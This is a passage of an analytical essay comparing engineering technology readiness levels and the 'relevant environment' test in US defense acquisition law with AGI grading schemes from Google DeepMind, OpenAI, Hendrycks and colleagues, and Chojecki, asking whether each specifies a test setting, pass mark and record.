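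Because the relevant environment has to represent the intended uses, a program can narrow the environment by narrowing those uses. If the army decided to give the retinal display only to vehicle crews, nobody would need to test it on a march. This can be a sensible decision, and the department lists relaxing program requirements among the ways an approving official may reduce risk. The readiness level then applies to a narrower use. A claim of general ability couldn't be narrowed in the same way, since each use the maker dropped would make the ability less general.

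### What the law asks

Congress used the term "relevant environment" in section 4252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which sets the rules for Milestone B approval of major defense acquisition programs, the department's largest purchases. At Milestone B, a senior official called the "milestone decision authority" approves or refuses a program's entry into engineering and manufacturing development.

Section 4252 doesn't define "relevant environment" or mention readiness levels. The department's guidebook does define the term, but the department describes the guidebook as recommendations, not mandatory policy. TRL 5 and TRL 6 both involve a relevant environment, so the phrase alone doesn't determine how complete the tested unit has to be.

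In 2006, Congress first required certifications before Milestone B. Under the version of the law that the Department of Defense quoted in 2023, a program could not receive Milestone B approval until the approving official certified that its technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment". The official had to base that finding on an independent review and a technical risk assessment.

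Public Law 118-159, of December 23, 2024, changed this. The official now has to confirm that certain factors "were considered in the decision to grant Milestone B approval". The second factor listed is that the technology has been demonstrated in a relevant environment. Congress also changed the section's title from "certification required before" approval to "factors to be considered before" approval.

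The new text is slightly awkward, because Congress phrased the factor as a fact ("has been demonstrated") but requires the official only to have considered it. The natural reading is that a program can now pass with a technology that nobody has demonstrated in a relevant environment, provided the official has weighed that. The same amendment also removed the official's power to waive the certification to meet critical national security objectives, which supports this reading. If demonstration were still compulsory, removing the waiver would have made the law stricter by allowing no exceptions, even in an emergency. That hardly fits the change from "certification" to "factors".

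So programs could pass with undemonstrated technology before 2024 as well, and the amendment matters partly because it removed a rule that made such cases visible. When an official waived the certification, the program's budget documents had to state prominently that it had not fully satisfied the requirements, until it did. Congress also removed a ban on delegating the certification.

In place of these, the official signs a written record that they considered the factors, keeps records of the basis for the decision, and sends the signed record to the congressional defense committees within 15 days. The committees can ask for an explanation and the underlying documents. The 2020 text of the U.S. Code had required, at the outset, a summary of the program's risks that identified any critical technologies not yet demonstrated in a relevant environment.

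The official must still ensure there is enough information to warrant entering full development. If a change alters the substantive basis for the decision, the program manager must report it immediately, and the official may rescind the approval. A readiness level that expired when its evidence no longer applied would work similarly, and would partly address Héder's complaint that the scale has no place for technologies whose environment has changed.

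Section 4272 still requires the Secretary of Defense to conduct or approve an independent technical risk assessment before Milestone B and before low-rate or full-rate production. The assessment must identify any critical technologies and manufacturing processes that have not been successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment. The official at Milestone B should therefore have a list of what remains unproven, but no longer has to certify that the technology has been demonstrated in such an environment. The 2024 act also narrowed this section. According to the amendment notes in PolicyRisk's *Independent Technical Risk Assessments*, Congress dropped an assessment, due before Milestone A, that had identified the technologies a program still needed to mature.

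The next defense act left both provisions on relevant environments unchanged, although Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes the act, signed on December 18, 2025, as an overhaul of how the department buys major systems. It removed one factor from section 4252, the one about the duties of a council that reviews military requirements. The relevant environment was still second among the remaining fourteen factors, according to PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, a copy of the section from April 2026. The duty in section 4272 to identify undemonstrated technologies had the same wording as before in August 2026, when CustomsMobile last checked the text in its *Independent technical risk assessments*.

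## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: what the text says about where a system is tested

A defense guidebook defines "relevant environment," and a federal statute uses the term. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) has no equivalent term for the setting of a test, but it discusses testing at some length, and a few passages come close to saying where a system should have to demonstrate its level. Morris and colleagues published the first version in November 2023, revised it in January 2024, and have revised it again since.

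### Six rungs and two columns

The scale is a table with rows for grades of performance and two columns, one for narrow systems and one for general systems. Narrow systems do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. General systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks and also have metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
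|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None given | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson, toxicity detectors; the best language models at short essays and simple code | None at the time |
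| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None at the time |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None at the time |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero and Stockfish (board games) | None at the time; the name for this cell is artificial superintelligence |

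In the January 2024 version, Level 4 is called "Virtuoso", a name much of the commentary still uses, but the threshold is the same. The comparison is with an unskilled person at Level 1 (with no percentile given), with adults who have the skill at Levels 2 to 4, and with everybody at Level 5.

The examples in the table date from 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since then. Moving one to a higher cell would require a test, but Morris and colleagues didn't use one to fill the table. They describe their placings as approximations based on the literature or their own experience with released systems, and they say an unambiguous classification would need a standardized benchmark. At NASA, reading about a valve and trying one out would not meet the success criteria for TRL 6.

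Four of the five narrow systems at the top two levels play board games, and for these it hardly matters where the system was tested. A chess program in use deals only with a legal position and a clock, so a match in a conference hall reproduces practically the whole operational environment. Few of the tasks in the general column can be reproduced so fully in a test.

The general column is also very wide. A tutor for all school subjects and a system that can do any desk job differ greatly in breadth, but both belong in it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI agents on several levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, reports their complaint that Morris and colleagues treat generality as binary.

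The Levels of AGI table doesn't list uses that testers could draw on to choose stressing conditions. Martinez-Plumed, Gomez Gutierrez and Hernandez-Orallo (2020), in *AI Watch Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, plotted the readiness of AI technologies against their generality. They found that narrow technologies could reach high readiness levels, while more general capabilities were still at low ones. The Levels table has a similar shape, with a full narrow column and a nearly empty general one, but its vertical axis is skill, so a system could reach a higher level without anyone having tried it outside a laboratory.

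### Six principles

Before presenting the table, Morris and colleagues give six principles that they think any definition of AGI should meet:

1. **Capabilities, not processes.** What counts is what a system can do. It need not think as people do or be conscious.
2. **Generality and performance.** A definition needs both. A chatbot that will discuss anything but is often wrong does not qualify.
3. **Cognitive and metacognitive tasks.** Physical skills add to generality but are not a requirement. The ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help is.
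4. **Potential, not deployment.** It is enough to demonstrate that a system can do the tasks. Nobody has to release it.
5. **Ecological validity.** Tests should use real tasks, and their value need not be economic. It can be social or artistic.
6. **The path to AGI, not a single endpoint.** Each level should come with its own metrics, its own risks and its own ways for people to work with the system.

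"Levels of AGI" uses its second and sixth principles to justify the layout of its table, and says the other four bear on measurement. None of the six mentions a place. The closest are the fourth, which says a definition of AGI should not require deployment, and the fifth, which concerns the choice of tasks.

### The four questions

Morris and colleagues write "model" in some places and "system" in others, and don't say whether either includes the scaffolding or a person who picks the best of several answers. They do discuss whether the people in the comparison group should be allowed to use tools, but leave the question open because the answer may depend on the task. For example, they would compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern driver-assistance features, because that is the realistic alternative.

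The levels do not specify a test setting. A system could qualify as Competent AGI after a night of tests on an isolated computer or after a month in a busy office. The levels also do not specify the setting for the skilled adults the system is compared with, though its percentile depends on how well they did. A translator with her own dictionaries and a free afternoon will do better than the same translator in an exam hall.

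In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) criticize the framework, listing it among the definitions whose proposed tests are mostly or entirely on individual agents. They suggest that many unexpected harms from AI systems arguably happened because developers had tested them before release on tasks without a social environment. The criticism is only partly fair, because Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to include interactive tasks and interpersonal skills, which need at least one other party. But they don't say whether that party should be a colleague, a customer or another program.

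**Against what pass mark?** *Levels of AGI* comes closer to answering this question than the others, but answers only half of it. Its percentiles set how well a system must do on one task. It does not say which tasks count as general, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some, such as the metacognitive ones, are compulsory.

A system's level depends on the share of tasks it must pass, which Morris and colleagues hesitate to fix. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and a system matches the median skilled adult on 172 of them, or 86%. They say that a system passing "the majority" of the tasks at some level can be assumed to have that level of generality, which would make this one a Competent AGI. A few lines later they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage". Under a 90% rule, which they give as an example, the system fails and remains an Emerging AGI. They also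 write that to show a system is not an AGI at some level, a tester only has to identify tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Read literally, this means the 28 failures would rule out Competent AGI whatever the required share. Presumably they mean that the failures would have to be numerous or on ordinary tasks.

Even the half that exists would take many skilled people to apply. Suppose 30 skilled translators do the same task as the system, and none does better. If one translator in ten could beat the system, there would still be about a 4% chance of this result, so the test supports a claim to the 90th percentile and not much more. To support the 99th percentile with similar confidence, testers would need about 300 skilled translators for that one task, all of whom fail to beat the system.

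Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, scored several families of AGI definition on whether independent judges could use them to rule on a claim. He gave the Levels high marks for making generality an explicit axis and for stating precisely what part autonomy plays. He marked them "partial" as a usable test, because the requirements describe future benchmarks instead of an actual one, and "partial" for the comparison with people, because the step from percentile to level needs more specification. He did all the scoring himself and says others still need to repeat it, but readers can check his reasons for the two "partial" marks against the Levels paper.

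Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI require no test record at any level, so they have no counterpart to NASA's success criteria. Aguilera Briones adds that no procedure governs how the levels or the choice of benchmarks would change, and that certification remains linked to the company that wrote the scale. If Google DeepMind announced that a model had reached Competent AGI, there would be no required record for outsiders to check.

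Morris and colleagues left much of this out on purpose. They say they do not propose a benchmark because the work is immensely complex and should involve other organizations and disciplines. That seems a good reason for one company not to design a benchmark alone, but it doesn't explain why the definitions leave out the test setting, which they could have included without choosing any tasks. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls the Levels a "first step".

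### DALL-E 2's two grades

In one passage, Morris and colleagues do note that a system may reach a level on a benchmark but fall short of it in practice. Their example is DALL-E 2, the image generator OpenAI released in 2022.

"Levels of AGI" estimates that DALL-E 2 is an Expert narrow system, since its images are of higher quality than most people can draw. The paper doesn't rate it Exceptional, because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. According to the paper, DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users found it too hard to write prompts that produced its best images. The evidence given is user studies of people struggling with prompts, and online marketplaces where skilled prompt writers sell their work.

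The two grades belong to two different tested units, the model with a skilled prompt writer and the model with an ordinary customer. Morris and colleagues list DALL-E 2 as Expert in their table, which is the grade for skilled use. If they grade every system this way, a level describes the best that anybody can get out of it, but they never state such a rule. A buyer who read "Expert" in the table would probably assume that it described the product as used by the buyer's own staff. *RAIL* (2026) describes a program that assigns readiness levels to AI technologies from written descriptions and gives doubtful cases the lower of two adjacent levels. Under that rule, DALL-E 2 would be Competent.

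The Expert grade also compares DALL-E 2 with the wrong group. By the paper's own definition, the percentile should be relative to adults who can draw, but the paper uses "most people", a much weaker group. DALL-E 2 may well have deserved the grade against working illustrators too, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

### Benchmarks that approximate real use

"Levels of AGI" concludes from the DALL-E 2 case that benchmarks should be ecologically valid, meaning that they should "approximate deployed rather than idealized performance". This is the closest the paper comes to a demonstration condition. Test conditions that approximate real use without being real use are roughly what engineers mean by a relevant environment.

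The requirement falls short in two ways. A benchmark designer can't tell whether a test approximates performance in use unless somebody has measured that performance, for this system or a similar one. The requirement therefore depends on evidence from an operational environment, and Morris and colleagues don't say who should collect it. They also don't ask the designer to find out which conditions are likely to make the system fail. For DALL-E 2 the stressing condition was a user with no experience of prompts, which Morris and colleagues knew only because people had already used such systems.

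A test of whether a system knows when to ask for help would have to be more realistic than most benchmarks, because the task must leave something out and someone must be available to supply it. Morris and colleagues make this ability a prerequisite for generality, so they in effect require the test to include part of a workplace, though they present the requirement as a kind of task.

"Levels of AGI" also says that open-ended and interactive tasks will probably have better ecological validity than traditional AI metrics or adapted intelligence tests. It acknowledges that such tasks are difficult to benchmark and that some would need qualitative evaluation, meaning a person's judgment instead of an automatic score.

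The demand for realism may also conflict with the demand for generality. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) report an argument that broad "holistic" benchmarks tend to be collections of unrelated small tasks. Each task may be a sound test of one thing, but the collection fails to match what users need. They also cite the objection that engineers can hardly test a system under "standard operating conditions" if its makers advertise it as able to act in any environment. For aircraft, engineers can use analysis to cover conditions they haven't tested, but there is no accepted theory that would let them do this for AI.

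Morris and colleagues propose a partial answer, a "living benchmark". Nobody can list every task that a general system could do, so they want the benchmark to include a way of generating and agreeing on new ones. This would make it harder to train a model to the test. As in a trial at sea, the developer would not know everything the system will face. But the testers would still choose the new tasks, so faults that nobody has imagined could remain hidden.

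"Levels of AGI" accepts that a system that passes may still fail some test in theory, but argues that at some point the remaining failures will be so specialized or atypical that they don't matter in practice. That may be right about tasks, but it is less convincing about circumstances. A system can do a task well in a test and fail at the same task when a file is missing or two managers want different things, and neither is atypical. A living benchmark could cover such cases if the people who run it changed the circumstances as well as adding tasks, but the paper mentions only adding tasks.

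### The autonomy table

The second table in *Levels of AGI* covers how people use a system, so it might look like the missing condition. It has six levels of autonomy. At the lowest, people work without AI. At the next five, the AI is, in order, a tool, a consultant that people call on, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and an agent that works on its own. For each level of autonomy, Morris and colleagues list the AGI levels that would "unlock" it and the risks it would bring. For example, a language model that summarizes documents on request is a consultant, a role they think an Emerging AGI or an Expert narrow system could likely fill. The risks at that level include people trusting the answers too much.

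A system's AGI level suggests how much autonomy it could be given, and designers and users then choose how much to give it, possibly much less. Morris and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars. Even when a car can drive itself anywhere, a learner or an examiner may want the automation off. Nothing in the table requires a system to work at some degree of autonomy in some setting before it is assigned an AGI level. If a company let a weak model run unsupervised, the model's AGI level wouldn't rise.

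In the discussion around its table, "Levels of AGI" lists four aspects of a system's use that strongly affect risk: the interface, the task, the scenario and the end user. An engineer defining a relevant environment for an AI system would need to specify all four. The paper considers them only after the system has a grade, when somebody decides how to use it.

### Potential versus deployment

In Principle 4, Morris and colleagues write that demonstrating a system can do the required tasks "should be sufficient for declaring the system to be an AGI", and that release into the open world should not be part of the definition. They compare two ways of defining AGI by its effect on jobs. Requiring that AGI has already replaced a certain amount of labor means that somebody must deploy it first, while requiring only that it be capable of replacing that labor does not. They prefer the second definition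 because deployment brings non-technical legal and social hurdles, as well as ethical and safety concerns. They raise the same objection to OpenAI's charter, since a system might be able to do economically valuable work but never produce the value because a law or custom prevents it.

On the readiness scale, release for ordinary use comes only at the top, if at all. Consider an AI system that decides insurance claims.

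| TRL | What the insurer's trial might look like | Does Principle 4 rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The model decides a set of old claims on a developer's computer | No |
| 5 | It works through simulated versions of the insurer's software, with some documents missing or contradictory | No |
| 6 | A prototype handles a full day's volume of realistic claims, partly connected to the insurer's real systems | No |
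| 7 | The prototype works on live claims in the insurer's office, and a clerk checks each decision before it goes out | No, though some of the reasons behind the principle still apply |
| 8 | The finished product passes all its tests, in simulated and operational scenarios | No |
| 9 | The finished product has decided real claims in ordinary business | Yes, except perhaps for a limited operational test |

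At TRL 7, the important case, the prototype has to work in its operational environment, but neither NASA nor the Department of Defense requires the technology to be available to anyone outside the trial. The clerk in the insurer's office is in the same position as the old lifeboat that sails alongside the new one.

TRL 9 does not exactly match deployment either. The department describes the final system working under mission conditions "such as those encountered in operational test and evaluation", and such testing can happen before the equipment goes to the whole force. A three-month trial in one branch, with the finished product deciding real claims without a clerk, might meet that description. It is hard to say whether Morris and colleagues would call the trial deployment, because they use "open world" without defining it.

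Their reasons do have some force against TRL 7. The insurer would need permission to use its customers' data, and a medical trial would need an ethics committee and the patients' consent. These requirements are easier to meet than those for release, but a regulator could still refuse, and the system would then stay at a lower level for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Engineers accept a similar limit with little objection. If a mission has no money for a test flight, its droplet radiator stays below TRL 6, however good it is.

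Testing some abilities in live use would itself cause harm. For example, nobody should test whether a model can manipulate voters by deploying it in a real election. Morris and colleagues lean toward including dangerous capabilities, such as deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry, in an AGI benchmark. They rely on Principle 4 to make that safe, because it lets testers keep the system in a sandbox. For these capabilities, a scale could reasonably require at most a test in a relevant environment.

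The best argument for the principle is that a capability can exist before anyone permits its use, and safety planners need to know about it then. If a level required deployment, a company could keep a very powerful model in its own laboratory, and the scale would show no progress until release. Fortune (2025) reports that a Google DeepMind safety paper described it as plausible that human-level AI would arrive by 2030 and could cause severe harm. Preparations for that have to begin before any hospital or bank buys the system.

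Forecasters separate feasibility from adoption for the same reason. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 forecast. If the question had been about adoption, the shift might have come from new expectations about law or business, and readers couldn't have told whether it came from those or from new expectations about the technology.

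This argument defeats a requirement that a system be deployed, but not a requirement that it be tested realistically. Principle 4 itself asks for a demonstration, which has to take place somewhere and can be good or bad evidence of the system's potential. A model that answers claims correctly on a developer's computer may have the potential to do the job in the office, but that test doesn't establish it. Aguilera Briones makes a related point about economic definitions of AGI, where feasibility without adoption is "hard to settle without deployment". For one job in one office, a supervised trial would settle much of the question.

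A trial still takes months, and a planner who waited for the result would lose part of the early warning that justified the principle. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and her co-authors doubt that one common language would be best for both assessing risk and measuring progress, and the choice of test setting is a good example. Aguilera Briones notes that false positives are tolerable in a definition meant to trigger protective action but not in one meant to support a public ruling. A laboratory result may therefore be enough for the safety planner, who wastes some preparation if it is wrong. If the insurer relies on the same result and it is wrong, customers with valid claims don't get paid.

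## Later AGI scales: do they name a test setting?

Morris and colleagues left building a benchmark for their levels to later work. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several academic groups have since produced their own scales, some with far more detail about testing than the 2023 paper had. Most of that detail concerns tasks and scores. Few of the scales specify where the test must take place, and the one that makes the setting its main criterion grades AI technologies for particular uses, not progress toward AGI.

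### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Ryan Burnell and twelve colleagues. Three of them (Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg) had also worked on the Levels. The paper was meant to give a way to measure how far a system is from human ability, which the Levels had not done.

Burnell and colleagues draw on psychology and neuroscience to divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and switching between tasks). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. They expect a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people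 can do.

Their protocol has three stages. Testers first run the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability, and the tasks should be kept private so that no model can have trained on them. They should vary in difficulty and format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and the ten percentages make up its "cognitive profile".

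The test covers the whole system, including its instructions, its built-in tools and any other AI systems it can call. Companies often don't disclose these parts, and a score for the bare model wouldn't represent the product that people use. Burnell and colleagues admit that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its searching rather than its memory. They let the designer of each test choose the tools, but say that the people compared with the system should get the same ones.

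All of this is still a plan, and the systems profiled in the paper are three hypothetical ones. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academics on private tests to fill them.

### Same conditions, different people

Burnell and colleagues propose testing people and systems under the same conditions, with the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. This fixes a problem in the Levels, where a system's percentile could depend on whether the translators it was compared with had dictionaries. The conditions can't match exactly, because a language model receives text directly while a person has to read it from a page. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it in print.

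Equal conditions can still be unrealistic, though. If the translator and the system both take the test in an exam hall, the comparison is fair, but it provides no evidence of how either would perform on a busy day in a translation office.

The comparison group is also different. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school (high school in the US), while the Levels compare a system with adults who have the skill in question. A representative sample is much easier to recruit, since the same few hundred people can take every test and there is no need to find 300 skilled translators for one task. But it sets a lower standard for specialist work. Most adults with a high-school education can't audit a company's accounts, so a system could do better than most of them and still be a poor auditor.

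This is one reason a cognitive profile can't be translated directly into a Level of AGI. Burnell and colleagues describe three example profiles: below the median on at least one faculty, above the median on all ten, and at the 99th percentile on all ten. The second and third resemble the thresholds for Competent and Virtuoso (the 2024 name for Level 4), but they don't assign either profile to a level, and doing so would take more work because the comparison group is different.

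The second profile is also harder to meet than it sounds. If the ten faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Mental abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about one person in eleven. The other ten would fall under the first profile, which according to Burnell and colleagues indicates "significant cognitive weaknesses" and probable trouble in some real-world contexts. Plenty of those people do their jobs well because their work doesn't depend much on the faculty they are weak in. We can't tell from a profile whether a weakness matters until somebody specifies the work.

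### A laboratory protocol

In readiness terms, the protocol describes a laboratory environment. Testers isolate one faculty at a time, much as engineers run a pump on a bench before they connect it to anything. The two composite faculties require several abilities to work together, so testing them is closer to testing a breadboard, but still without the surroundings of any particular use. The unit may be a finished product. The readiness scale has no natural place for a finished product tested in a laboratory, because engineers normally improve the unit and the setting together. Even then, the evidence is at about TRL 4, because the setting decides what the test can establish.

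The protocol falls slightly short even of TRL 4, because NASA's criteria also require a team to define the potentially relevant environment in writing, and the protocol includes no such step. The paper's appendix would be a good starting point for that definition. It divides the ten faculties into many smaller abilities, some of which office work would strain every day, such as ignoring distractions, noticing one's own errors, remembering to do something at the right moment, and handling contradictory goals. An insurer could build a test in which a system has to do all four while processing claims for an afternoon. Under the protocol, tasks should test such abilities separately, which makes failures easier to diagnose but doesn't show how well a system can combine them.

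Burnell and colleagues write that before anyone deploys a system in a specific context, it is "absolutely critical" to evaluate it on the important workflows there, and they don't present the profile as a substitute for such tests. In their account, cognitive tests help explain failures and guide improvements, while tests in real use inform decisions about deployment and help predict economic effects.

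They also grant that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in practical work. That weakens their prediction that a system with the second profile, above the median on all ten faculties, "is likely to perform well in many real-world contexts". The prediction may well be true, but only tests in those contexts could confirm it. Failure is stronger evidence, because a system that can't do something most people can lacks the generality of human intelligence, wherever it was tested.

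The protocol covers the record of a test better than its setting. Besides the outside audit, Burnell and colleagues want testers to estimate the uncertainty of every score, since a generative system can do well on a task once and badly the next time. They also attribute uncertainty to poor tasks and tasks that fail to isolate the faculty. Because the tasks are private, readers can't inspect the questions and have to trust the auditor.

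### A percentage of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) came out five months before Google DeepMind's framework, with a similar list of ten abilities and a single score. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on which test results tend to go together. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a system that reaches 100% is an AGI.

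| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

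Both models come from OpenAI, which released the much newer GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the totals are now useful mainly for showing how the method works. The method divides each ability into narrower ones with their own weights. GPT-5's 7% for on-the-spot reasoning is the sum of 2 points out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 out of 2 for reasoning about what other people know, 1 out of 1 for planning, and 0 out of 1 for adapting to an unstated rule that changes.

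A person awards these points by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, with examples, and let graders use the best tests available. They usually treat a good score on a particular dataset as necessary for credit but not sufficient. They also advise graders to rephrase questions, in case a company has trained its model on something close to the test. The method will therefore age more slowly than a fixed benchmark, but two graders can arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and let readers decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

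Hendrycks and colleagues don't require a particular test setting, and they warn that the score doesn't directly predict automation or economic effects. But a few of their tasks need something like ordinary use. To test long-term memory storage, a grader might ask for the grocery list from earlier in the day, the ending of a novel draft the system read yesterday, or a balance sheet in the format they discussed this week. A grader can't run these tests in one sitting. They are the tasks closest to working life, and both models scored zero on them.

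The total score can hide such a failure. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% overall and 0% on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities beside the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest components. NASA applies that idea strictly by giving a system the level of its least mature part. Under NASA's rule, GPT-5 would have scored 0% instead of 57%.

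### Workarounds and the tested unit

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss two examples of what they call "capability contortions", where a system relies on a strength to make up for a weakness and so looks more capable than it is.

In the first case, a system that can't store new memories keeps everything in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. A programmer might load an entire codebase into it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the system's attention, and doesn't work for tasks that build up context over days or weeks. In the second case, a system that misremembers facts looks them up with a search tool. This helps with published facts, but they argue that it can't replace a memory that grows with experience and holds, for example, what a colleague said last month.

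Burnell and colleagues would count both workarounds as part of the tested unit if they are built into the system. So one group could credit a product for answering correctly with a search tool, while the other marked the same product down for needing it. The choice depends on what the grade is for. Someone who wants to know whether the system has a humanlike memory has to take the search tool away, but an insurer that wants its claims decided has no reason to.

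A longer test would settle part of the disagreement without anyone having to decide what counts as memory. If a context window fails after two weeks of accumulated work, a system that depends on one will fail a three-week trial. If the system passes, the workaround is good enough for jobs of that length. Hendrycks and colleagues have identified what engineers call a stressing condition, but they use it to argue about what intelligence is and don't make it part of the test.

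### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's scale is much shorter. The company showed it to employees on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to PYMNTS, a financial news site. Executives and other senior leaders drew it up, according to The Edge Singapore. An internal document gives the stages in a phrase each, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024):

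1. Chatbots, with conversational language
2. Reasoners, with human-level problem-solving
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization

According to Quartz, a Reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools. Press reports also said an Agent can spend several days taking actions for a user. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second.

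"No access to tools" is a test condition of a sort, but it applies to the person the AI is compared with, and the reports leave open whether the AI may use any. "Several days" rules out a quick exam, but an agent could spend those days in a sandbox or in a company's live accounts. OpenAI could claim the last stage from a simulation because the wording is "can do", even though an organization's work involves customers, suppliers and laws and so seems to require a test in the real world. None of the stages has a pass mark or a required record.

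It is also unclear which stage counts as AGI. Goldman (2024) raises this question in the headline of the Fortune article *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* and points to OpenAI's older definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition at the fifth stage or earlier.

OpenAI's more recent statements on AGI are looser. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the press at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman named a model,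 but his claim about an AGI era includes no test setting, pass mark or record, so an assessor has nothing to check.

The contract he mentioned was with Microsoft, and the two companies reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. That would be close to the opposite of Morris and colleagues' fourth principle, because the only sure way to demonstrate such profits is to sell the product. Profit, like a chatbot's user numbers, is not a test record, and it is poor evidence of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

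### Gates and batteries

The scale in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) has the most exact pass marks. It defines five levels of "Autonomous AI", from systems that need human oversight at every step (AAI-0) to AGI (AAI-4). The basic unit of testing is a *battery*, a set of tasks with a rule for sampling and scoring them under a fixed budget of time, computation or human help. Batteries belong to families such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction.

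A system's score for a family is its lowest score on any battery in it. Suppose it gets 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60 on three reasoning batteries. It averages 0.78, but its family score is 0.60, so it fails a gate set at 0.70. To reach a level, it has to pass the gate in every family and keep passing while testers make controlled changes to the mix of tasks and to the environment. A strong result in mathematics can't make up for a weak memory, although it can when the score is a percentage of AGI.

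Chojecki's rule about controlled changes is the closest any of these AGI scales comes to a stress test, such as raising the temperature in a vacuum chamber. But Chojecki doesn't connect the changes to any use, so they may not be the ones likely to break a system in an office or a bank. It is therefore still a laboratory test, though a tougher one than most.

Chojecki also has a proposal for the problem of coverage, which the US defense department solves for aircraft with accepted theory. He treats batteries as points in a space, with a distance between any two. If a system's score can't change faster than some fixed rate L as one moves through that space, then

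|score on battery A − score on battery B| ≤ L × distance from A to B.

If L is 2 and a new battery lies 0.05 from one that the system has already taken, the two scores can differ by at most 0.1, so testers don't need to run the new one. With enough well-spaced batteries, they could bound the system's scores across a whole region of tasks.

This is the right kind of theory for the purpose, but so far it is only mathematics, with no data. Chojecki assumes that L exists and doesn't estimate it for any real system. The distance also depends on how scores are distributed, so someone would apparently have to run systems in an unfamiliar workplace to measure how far that workplace is from the laboratory's test batteries.

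To reach the top level, AGI, a system must keep improving itself across diverse test batteries, which Chojecki expresses as a positive rate of change in its score. A system that could do every human job but had stopped improving would not qualify.

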